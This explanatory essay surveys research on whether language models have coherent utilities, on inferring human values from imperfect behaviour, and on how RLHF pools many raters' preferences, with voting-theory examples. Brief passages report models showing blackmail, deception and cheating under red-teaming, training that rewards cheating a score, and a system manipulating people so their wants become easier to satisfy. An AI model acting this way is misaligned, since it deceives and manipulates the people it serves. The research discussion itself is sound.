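People often act without comparing outcomes. The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen distinguished a logic of consequences, in which a person asks which action will have the best results, from a logic of appropriateness, in which the person asks what someone in their position should do in this kind of situation. A juror, for example, listens to the evidence because that is what jurors do. In 2004 Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had students play a game in which each could cooperate or take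 advantage of the other. About a third cooperated at first when the researchers called it the Wall Street Game, and about two thirds when they called it the Community Game, although the payoffs were the same.

Someone who thinks people are hidden maximisers could say that the name only changed what the students expected their partners to do, and that may be part of the explanation. The result is at least as hard to explain for anyone who thinks people are naturally balanced and kind, because changing two words made many of the students noticeably less generous. Both views treat a person's motives as fixed, but the students' behaviour depended a good deal on what kind of situation they thought they were in.

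### Whether language models have utility functions

The comparison also depends on what machines are like. Omohundro and Bostrom were reasoning about systems that nobody had built, but researchers can now ask language models about their preferences. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) did so systematically in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, then fitted a utility to each outcome. As in the models of Moral Machine voters, each utility varies randomly around an average. If two averages differ by 1 and the difference between the two utilities has a standard deviation of 1, the language model should pick the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time.

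The larger models gave more coherent answers. Circular preferences fell below 1% in the largest, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices well. The larger models also came closer to treating gambles as expected-utility theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions instead of offering two options, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have values in a meaningful sense. Some of these values were disturbing; for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

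The ratio of ten to one is less secure than the general finding of coherence, because it depends on the researchers' assumption that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. As an invented example, suppose a model's utility for saving *N* people is 0.2 × ln *N* plus a constant for their country. Saving ten times as many people adds only 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46. If the constants for two countries differ by 0.46, the ratio is ten to one, yet the model would choose the favoured country only 68% of the time when the numbers are equal. A moderate bias in answers can therefore produce an alarming ratio when the model's utility rises only slightly with the number of lives.

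The best-known critics are Khan and colleagues, who showed that models' stated preferences could change with irrelevant details of the question, such as the answer format. One of them, Stephen Casper, told the news site TechCrunch that he had come to see models as imitators without stable, coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem by presenting each pair of options in both orders. But with this method, a model that always picks the first option seems to value both equally, when it is only responding to their order.

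The two results are easier to reconcile than they seem. A model may rank outcomes consistently when every question has the same form but rank them differently when the form changes, much as Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants did. Some of the coherence may also come from easy questions. Nearly all human writing treats peace as better than war, so a model that had only learned what people usually say would rank many pairs correctly. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, so neither can show whether newer models are more coherent, as they may be if coherence grows with size.

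A model could give perfectly coherent answers about its preferences without being a maximiser in Omohundro's sense. His chess robot steals money because it will do anything that raises its expected score. A model whose answers favour saving ten lives over saving one may do nothing to save anyone unless instructed. To find out whether a model acts on its stated preferences, researchers have to observe its behaviour over long tasks, including some where those preferences conflict with its instructions.

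### Humanlike motives in machines

Some AI researchers now think that language models are more like people than like the chess robot. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, from March 2026, contrasts them with AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go by playing against itself and learned nothing about people. Language models first learn to predict huge amounts of human writing, a stage called pretraining. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that models "inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, makes the more modest claim that pretraining gives models a fairly innate understanding of human values.

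Someone can understand a motive without having it, as a good confidence trickster does. And if models inherit human motives, they inherit them from everyone whose writing they learned from. Libraries hold Arendt's report on the Eichmann trial and also the speeches of the regime he served. Transformer also mentions that researchers trying to provoke bad behaviour in models have found blackmail, deception and cheating, all of which people practised long before computers. People who find a humanlike machine reassuring are probably picturing the compassionate, balanced human of Omohundro's chapter.

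Bostrom partly foresaw this in 2012, when he wrote that an AI copied directly from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. A language model, however, has no single human original. After pretraining, its developers usually train it to act as one consistent assistant, which may suppress much of the variety it started with.

If today's models are not simple maximisers, the genie's literalness has become the least accurate part of the comparison. A current language model given the instruction "keep the patients happy" can explain why the nurse should not drug them. Muehlhauser and Helm were right that someone has to make a machine act on that understanding, but they expected the machine to lack it.

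A few models trained on human text cannot refute Bostrom's claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently, because the claim is about which minds are possible. Training also still involves maximisation, since developers adjust a model to raise its score. That score can omit things they care about, as it did for the boat that went in circles collecting points. A model trained this way may learn to cheat in whatever ways the score rewards, even if it has no fixed utility function.

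Omohundro's prediction about self-improvement is harder to judge because it was about systems powerful enough to redesign themselves and remove their own inconsistencies. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Parkes, by contrast, says in Harvard Magazine's *Rationality and Robots* that he does not expect AI ever to be perfectly rational, because some problems will always take too much computation. He thinks it may depart from rationality in different ways from people. If so, neither economic man nor a real person would be a reliable guide to how a machine behaves, and researchers would have to find its inconsistencies by experiment, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with people and bets.

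## Inferring values from the behaviour of people who do not maximise

Russell proposes that machines learn what people want by observing what they do. But people don't always do what is best by their own standards, so the machine needs a model of how people's goals lead to their actions. Any error in that model can distort the values it infers.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores situations or actions, and the system learns behaviour that earns a high total score. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the reverse problem of working out the reward function from observed behaviour, which they assumed was optimal. They suggested using the method to teach machines a skill from examples, or to find out what a natural system is optimising.

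Even optimal behaviour fits many reward functions. A cyclist who always takes the canal path to work may care about quiet, safety or the café on the way. Her route is also optimal if she cares about nothing, because then every route is equally good. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem degeneracy. It proposes choosing a reward function that fits the observed behaviour and makes it better than the alternatives by the widest possible margin. This rules out the explanation that the cyclist cares about nothing, but it also favours strong preferences over weak ones, however strong hers are.

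### Choices with random error

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe the Boltzmann-rational model as the most popular way to represent people who choose partly at random. It assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. If options A and B have utilities U(A) and U(B), the probability of choosing A is:

P(A) = e^(β × U(A)) / (e^(β × U(A)) + e^(β × U(B)))

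β measures the person's precision. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows, they come closer to always picking the better option. If A is better by 1 unit of utility, someone with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and someone with β = 3 chooses it 95% of the time.

Under this model, people's mistakes help show how strong their preferences are. A perfectly rational man who slightly prefers tea to coffee always picks tea, and so does one who can't stand coffee. If both had a precision of 1, the first might pick tea 73% of the time and the second 95%, so an observer could tell them apart.

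But the observer must already know β, because the formula depends only on β multiplied by the difference in utility. A precision of 3 with a difference of 1 gives the same 95% as a precision of 1 with a difference of 3. A man who nearly always picks tea may like it much more than coffee, or he may like it a little more and choose carefully. For the same reason, the observer cannot tell from two people's choices which of them cares more.

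### When disagreement looks like noise

The Boltzmann-rational model treats every choice of the worse option as an error. This is a problem when an engineer fits one model to the choices of people who disagree, because the model then treats some of their disagreement as error.

Suppose a town of 1,000 people has to choose between a library and a swimming pool. Half of them prefer the library, half prefer the pool, and each person chooses their preferred option 95% of the time. If each person answers once, about 475 library supporters and 25 pool supporters will choose the library, so each option will get about 500 votes. An engineer who fits a single model to these answers will estimate equal utility for the two options and conclude that the townspeople are indifferent, although each of them has a clear preference.

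An uneven split gives a less obvious error. If 70% of the people value the library 1 unit above the alternative and 30% value it 1 unit below, the library gets about 68% of the votes. With a precision of 3, the model describes everyone as slightly preferring the library, by 0.25 units, although nobody in the town has that preference.

Asking each person the same question twice would distinguish the divided town from a town of indifferent people. In the divided town, a person's two answers match 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), but in an indifferent town they match only half the time. Asking more people once would not help, because both towns would produce the same even split. The engineer must also record who gave which answer. Datasets of pooled ratings for training reward models can lose this information too.

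### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Keeping each person's data separate does not solve the problem of interpreting one person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts from it.

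Suppose a man runs along a station platform and catches his train. He may want to catch it and be good at getting what he wants. He may want to miss it but always do whatever serves his goals worst. Or he may have no goal and run whenever train doors start to close. Watching him for longer can't settle which explanation is right, because all three can predict the same behaviour in every situation he could ever be in. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner, meaning a procedure that maps reward functions to behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour regardless.

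Scientists often deal with such cases by preferring the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of the planner and the reward function. The rule fails by this measure. Suppose the shortest program for the man's behaviour has a million lines. His behaviour could be calculated from a full description of his planner and goals in a few more lines, so no such description can be much shorter than a million lines. The explanation that he has no goal needs only the million lines for his behaviour and a note that he has no goal, so it is about as short as any explanation can be. The perverse explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, one for the goal and one for the planner, so it is hardly any longer.

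Armstrong and Mindermann also suspect that the sensible explanation is much longer than the silly ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. The sensible explanation has to include exact information about biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to include judgments about what counts as a bias, which vary between cultures and even within one person.

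This last claim is a conjecture, and the whole argument depends on the choice of programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is very short, but that language would have the answer built into it. The result about minus signs is enough to show that simplicity alone won't identify what a person wants.

Evidence from inside a mind could help us infer a person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confident manner that he has an even better hand. If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could read the code and see which calculation it made. If she is human, neuroscientists would first have to establish what her brain activity represents,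 which would require further assumptions.

These mistakes are more dangerous when a machine can influence the people it learns from. A system might show someone a manipulative advert and, when he buys the product, infer that he wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a system assigns even a small probability to this conclusion, it may have an incentive to change people's behaviour, because people with simpler desires are easier to satisfy.

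### Why people can understand each other

People constantly work out what others want, and they often reach the same conclusions. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation. They call these normative assumptions.

People probably get some of these assumptions by using themselves as a model. A woman who sees the man running on the platform can ask what she would want if she were running like that. She would want to catch the train, so she assumes he does too and never considers the perverse explanation. This works only if he resembles her in some way, so she has to assume that people are alike in some respect before she can learn how they differ.

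An observer watching a man at a railway station does not have to assume that he shares her goals. If she assumes that he gets from goals to actions in roughly the way she does, she can tell which train he wants even if she is travelling in the opposite direction. The argument for a shared human psychology gives this assumption some support, since it concerns how people's minds work more than what they value. She is more likely to go wrong if she also assumes that his goals match hers. For instance, a visitor who saw the players in Papua New Guinea turn down generous offers in the ultimatum game might think they had made a mistake.

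How varied people's values seem also depends on what an observer assumes they have in common. Suppose Ann and Ben earn the same salary, and Ann saves for old age while Ben spends everything. An observer who assumes that they plan equally well will conclude that Ben cares less about his old age, while one who assumes that they care equally about old age will conclude that Ben plans less well. Their bank statements are consistent with both explanations. So researchers can't use behaviour alone to measure how much people's values differ, because the result depends on how much they assume planning ability differs.

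Other evidence would help, such as whether Ben regrets his spending or would sign up for automatic saving. But deciding whether his regret or his spending is the better guide to what he values requires another normative assumption.

### When the model of people is wrong

Engineers have tried to find out how much harm a wrong assumption about people's biases does. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still finishes late. She presumably underestimated the work. But a system that assumed people overvalue immediate rewards might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so she can write it again.

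Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn people's biases, so that programmers would not have to guess them. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around grid maps to collect rewards. Some were short-sighted or misjudged risks, and half of the 12 kinds also made random Boltzmann errors. The network inferred the rewards from the demonstrators' behaviour. The researchers then calculated what percentage of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

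| Simulated demonstrator | Assume perfect choice | Assume Boltzmann errors | Learn biases, some rewards known | Learn biases, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Random errors only | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Random errors and unforeseen temptation | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |

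Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But the network also planned imperfectly, which lost more reward than learning the biases gained. When the demonstrator made no mistakes, the best network-based method recovered less than 90% of the reward, while an exact planning program recovered 98.1%. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so this loss may be much smaller now.

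Inferring values would require normative assumptions even with better networks. Shah and colleagues had to assume that a demonstrator plans the same way on similar tasks, which they admit is a strong assumption. One of their methods also required the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. The other assumed that demonstrators are close to rational, so it began with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner.

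When the researchers left out that starting point, the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet for the demonstrator who made no mistakes, this version predicted moves on new maps correctly 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the version that began near rationality. It predicted behaviour better while learning almost nothing about the goal, which is the danger Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

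Biases can also make people's goals easier to infer. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with four possible sets of preferences about speed and other things. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they preferred. Short-sighted drivers, who planned only three steps ahead, left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour revealed more about their preferences. An observer who knew how far ahead the drivers planned gained about half the information needed to identify the short-sighted drivers' preferences, but less than 1% for the drivers who planned further ahead.

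This advantage depends on having the right model. Chan and colleagues found that if a robot wrongly assumed Boltzmann errors, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its original guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. A robot using the Boltzmann-rational model would conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. In many cases, though, the robot did better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. The demonstrators were again simulated, so the results do not show how easily a robot could identify the biases of real people, who have many at once.

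Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a model of people can be arbitrarily close to their real behaviour and still lead to a very large error about their goals. Their proof applies when people can choose from a continuous range of actions. It relies on an imaginary person who deviates from the model at precisely the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

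More reassuringly, Hong and colleagues also prove that the expected error in the inferred goal is at most proportional to the average error in the model, provided that behaviour responds smoothly to reward. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause them to switch to vanilla. They found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, even though the condition seems natural.

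They then collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model of the players more realistic, its estimate of the pad's location became steadily more accurate. Small errors in the model did not cause disastrous errors in the estimate.

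This evidence is encouraging for clumsy players who share a goal, but it does not show that the method can handle people with different goals. Hong and colleagues combined all ten people's games into one imitation of a human player. That does little harm when everyone is trying to land on the same pad. If half the players had wanted to land on the left and half on the right, the combined data could have misled the researchers in the same way as the votes for the library and the pool. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not settle whose rewards a system should learn or how to combine different people's values.

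*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares the standard models mathematically. It finds that a method that assumes people choose perfectly tolerates no errors in that assumption, while the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates many. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly how far behaviour can depart from a model before the error in the inferred preferences passes a chosen limit.

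*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies the errors that the Boltzmann-rational model can tolerate, including a wrong value for β. In a single choice, for example, a wrong β stretches or shrinks the inferred differences between options but keeps the options in the same order. The model is much less reliable for people who take a worse action more often than a better one. If a man sincerely wants to give up smoking but smokes on most days, the model would imply that he prefers to smoke.

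### Whether there are determinate values to find

Nearly all these tests have a correct answer, because the researchers chose the demonstrators' goals. Nobody can look up the correct answer for a real person's values, and some writers on AI safety doubt there is one. They think "human values" is a convenient description of what people say and do, not something inside a person that a machine could find.

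On their view, anyone who infers a person's values has to make choices that the facts about the person do not settle. If a woman says different things at different times, the researcher has to decide which statement counts. A researcher who divides the mind into conscious and unconscious parts may attribute different values to her than a Freudian who divides it into three, and each account may be internally consistent. Sometimes a person may have no preference until someone asks for one. A man offered tea or coffee may not have had a view, and his choice may depend on whether he happens to imagine a large coffee and a small tea. Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment with bets is good evidence that this sometimes happens, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that even the order of questions can change how people judge their own values.

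Writers who hold this view want more work on safety methods that do not require a machine to learn values, such as limiting what it can do. Some would rather it obey laws and norms that people have already written down.

Defenders of value learning can accept that there is no single true account of a person's values and still think a model of them is useful. Doctors can't define health precisely and may disagree about whether a marathon runner with ruined knees is healthier than a slightly overweight office worker, but they all agree that a broken leg needs treatment. Likewise, almost any reasonable method of inferring values will show that people don't want to be injured at random or to lose someone they love. Most people also think their friends understand what matters to them, although their friends have no theory of human values.

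People's values can also differ clearly even when they are indeterminate. There may be no fact about exactly how strongly the devout man objects to pork, but he objects to it more than a man who eats bacon every morning does.

The defence is weaker for a powerful machine that can create situations nobody has faced before. Two models of a man's values may give the same results for everything he eats this year, but differ if surgeons could give him a stomach a thousand times larger so that he could enjoy eating all day. One model may rate this as an enormous benefit and the other as the ruin of his life, and he may have no settled view that would show which is right. Some defenders therefore say that engineers should rely on a model of values only in the range of situations where they have tested it, as scientists do with other models. A machine built on this principle would have to detect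 when it had left that range and stop optimising.

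## Training one model on the preferences of many people

Engineers who train a chatbot usually have ratings from many people but want a single model. The reward model therefore gives each answer one score, however much the raters disagree. Their differences can wrongly be treated as noise, as in the example of the town divided between a library and a pool. Researchers have worked out mathematically what the score represents.

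### What the reward model learns

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers *a* and *b* have scores r(a) and r(b), the probability that a rater prefers *a* is:

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

This is the Boltzmann-rational model with a precision of 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

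Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Then 55% prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. No scores can reproduce all three results. If A's score is slightly above B's, and B's is so far above C's that everyone prefers B to C, the formula implies that nearly everyone prefers A to C, but only 55% do.

The program can only find the scores that fit most closely. With those scores, each answer's total predicted wins against its rivals equal its actual wins, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score also has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by their actual wins.

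| Answer | Share preferring it to each rival | Total | Fitted score (A set at 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 over B, 0.55 over C | 1.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 over A, 1.00 over C | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.45 over A, 0 over B | 0.45 | −0.99 |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to either of the other two options. The fitted model predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do.

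Adding up wins in this way is called the Borda count, the voting rule that Noothigattu and colleagues discussed for driverless cars. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that pooled training ranks answers by Borda count if the engineers have unlimited data and sample every pair equally often. Uneven sampling can change the winner. For example, A would come first if raters never compared B with C.

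B is a reasonable choice in some respects, since nobody ranks it last and 45% of raters rank A last. Whether it is better on average depends on how strongly people feel. If everyone's favourite answer is worth 1 to them, their least favourite is worth 0, and A's supporters value B at 0.9, then B averages 0.945 and A averages 0.55. If A's supporters value B at only 0.1, B averages 0.505, which is less than A's 0.55. The raters' rankings are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from comparisons like these can always rank answers by average utility. Pooled training does rank them correctly in some cases, such as when people's values vary around the average in the same way for every answer.

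Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users have rich parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but greatly harms those who need the money. If four in five students lose 1 point by reading about the grant and one in five gains 50, mentioning it is worth 9.2 points on average, but a response that mentions it loses 80% of comparisons. They add that giving little weight to extreme preferences can also be a safeguard, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

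The same problem arises when raters follow different instructions. In a dataset from Anthropic, some raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half of the data and a third on all of it, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts, the one trained on helpfulness for 52.4%, and the one trained on all the data for 25.1%. The developers could not have used the harmlessness data alone, because the model trained on it did no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer.

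Raters may also have a reason to lie. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.90, C's would rise to 1.00, and A would win with 1.10. To plan this, they would need to know roughly how others were voting. Paid raters seldom know that, but an organised group of users giving feedback on a public chatbot might.

### How much a single reward model can cost

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result for training with a single reward model. They compare how well a group would do with a model trained for it alone and with the pooled model, each scored by the group's own reward function. Under their assumptions, the gap is at least:

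K × ε × (1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the raters and ε measures how much more distinctive its preferences are than those of other groups. K depends on technical features of the training. If ε is above zero, the pooled model must serve the group worse than its own model would. The guaranteed gap is 1.8 times as large for a group that makes up a tenth of the raters as for one that makes up half.

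The theorem shows that one reward model cannot serve a distinctive group perfectly, but the loss could be small, so "impossibility" is a strong word for the result. The theorem also does not show that several reward models would be enough, since a single chatbot would still have to answer everyone.

Experiments suggest that a reward model trained on the preferences of two groups can be much less accurate for the smaller one. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences and trained one reward model on their choices. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70.4% of the time. This fell to 48.8% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42%, which is worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the larger group was about 72% in both cases. The researchers designed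 the groups to disagree, so the figures do not measure how inaccurate such a model would be for real minorities.

One proposal is to train the chatbot to maximise the satisfaction of whichever group is worst off. In a test against the original, untuned model, the smaller group preferred the answers of a chatbot trained this way 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a chatbot trained on data in which the larger group outnumbered the smaller ten to one. But a rule that always favours the worst-off group can be unfair, because a small group that is very hard to satisfy could determine the answers everyone else gets.

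In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) instead measure the loss to the whole population. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the utility available. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses with some random error. β is again the precision of people's choices, and at β = 5 someone picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time.

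Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose one answer among many is so specialised that 20% of people value it at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80% value it at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With β = 5, the first group nearly always chooses the specialised answer, and the second group, which cares little either way, chooses it 38% of the time. Overall it wins almost exactly half its comparisons, as does every other answer, so the totals don't distinguish it from the others, although its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

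Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2, or 2.5 in this example, where β = 5. RLHF does worse, with a distortion between 2.5 and 6.4 when training can change the model freely. Developers usually limit how far training moves a model from its starting point, and under such a limit RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when raters mostly compare answers that the starting model hardly ever gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but may give inaccurate scores to the answers that the chatbot can still give under the limit.

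An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible distortion, with or without the limit. It treats training as a game in which two players each pick an answer, and the player whose answer more people prefer wins. In the example with A, B and C, it would always choose A, which 45% of people rank last. So a method can have the best worst-case average and still give a large minority the answer they like least. The bounds describe the worst populations the researchers could construct and do not estimate how much real users lose.

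### Arrow's theorem and the social-choice reply

Social choice theory is the study of how groups can turn individual preferences into joint decisions. Its most famous result is the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951, which concerns rules for combining people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Arrow wanted a rule that gives a complete and consistent group ranking for any set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should rank it higher too. The group's ranking of two options should also depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, where one person's strict preferences always decide the group's ranking.

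Pooled training avoids dictatorship by violating the last condition. In the example, A beats B by 55 to 45 when they are the only answers. Adding C makes B win, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B. Every rater ranks B and C next to each other, so C could be B with clumsier wording. A developer could therefore make an answer win by adding worse copies of it to the list.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) warn that chatbots may often produce such near-copies, which voting theorists call clones. Clones can also hurt an option under other voting rules. In one of their examples, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, but the Indian restaurant wins because someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately, which splits its vote.

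Arrow's theorem shows that a rule for combining preferences must violate at least one of the theorem's conditions, not that combining preferences is hopeless or that alignment is impossible. Many respectable voting rules violate independence. The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. Information about how strongly people feel would allow other rules, if engineers could collect it reliably. The theorem does not apply to a system that gives different people different answers, since such a system needs no group ranking.

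Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers already combine people's preferences and should do so openly, using a deliberately chosen method. Developers could select raters to represent the people the system will affect, as organisers select members of a citizens' assembly. Several raters could rank the same answers, and a voting rule chosen in advance could combine the rankings before training. Alternatively, developers could train a model to predict each rater's scores from information about the rater, then use it to simulate the scores of a representative population.

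Some rules also give people less reason to lie. Suppose one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the system uses the average, the first rater can lower it from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If it uses the median, the result is 6 whatever the first rater says.

This is a good case for making the choice of rule explicit, but the theory does not say which rule is right. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules each choose a different winner:

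| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

C wins under the Borda count, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Under instant runoff, C drops out for having the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The third rule, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the rule discards the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins. LaCroix would call the choice of rule a question of governance, which engineers cannot settle by themselves.

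The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) agrees that voting theory helps identify failures in how developers combine feedback, but cautions that classical social choice theory misses distinctive aspects of alignment. One difference is that voters choose from a fixed ballot, while a reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated.

### Whether models vary less than people

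The theory predicts that a model trained on pooled ratings will favour a single answer where people are divided, and early studies of models that are now obsolete found signs of this. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to American opinion-poll questions with the public's. One OpenAI model tuned on human feedback gave answers approving of President Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, although the public was split. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues found that, after tuning, the spread of models' answers to survey questions was generally less like the public's than before.

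For a much larger comparison, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as for help with writing or travel, and chose the best of four answers. The researchers had selected three of the answers to express different values. For most requests, two of the three leaned toward opposite ends of one dimension, either traditional versus secular values or economic and physical security versus self-expression, and the third was balanced. These two dimensions account for much of the variation in the World Values Survey. The fourth answer was a language model's ordinary response, which the main analysis left out.

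The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had another model classify the answers. People's choices varied widely on both dimensions in every country, with the centre near "balanced". In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that contained only 41% of people's scores. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' scores shifted toward tradition and security.

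The comparison exaggerates how much people vary. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned these two dimensions, roughly seven for each, so a few arbitrary choices could change someone's score a lot. Each model's score was steadier because it came from all the requests. But the noise in people's scores cannot explain why nearly all the models were on the same side of the human average.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied variety in models' answers more generally. The researchers collected 26,000 real requests that have many good answers and gave 100 of them to 25 models, 50 times each. They used software to represent the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, then compared the lists to get a similarity score, which is close to 1 for answers with similar meanings. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above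 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

They also gathered 31,250 human ratings, from 25 people per item, and found that reward models matched the average rating less closely on items where people disagreed. Even a perfect reward model would show some of this drop, because an average of 25 ratings is less precise when the ratings are far apart.

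In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues questioned much of this evidence. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be low. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of them also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

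Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 9,000 metaphors on 12 topics from 15 newer models. Time was among the topics with the least varied answers. Of the 750 answers about time, 80.5% mentioned a river, but some compared time to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier. Many people might say "river" too. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, and that settling the question requires collecting people's answers to the same requests.

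Zhang and colleagues' study is better evidence about values than the other two, which mostly measure originality, because it includes people and its questions are about choices that express values. A model could compare time to a river in every answer and still treat religious and secular users fairly. It could also use a new metaphor each time and always take the secular side.

### Raters, pooling and sharpening

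A tuned model's answers could be narrow because of who the raters are, how developers combine the ratings, or how training uses the resulting scores, and each cause needs a different remedy.

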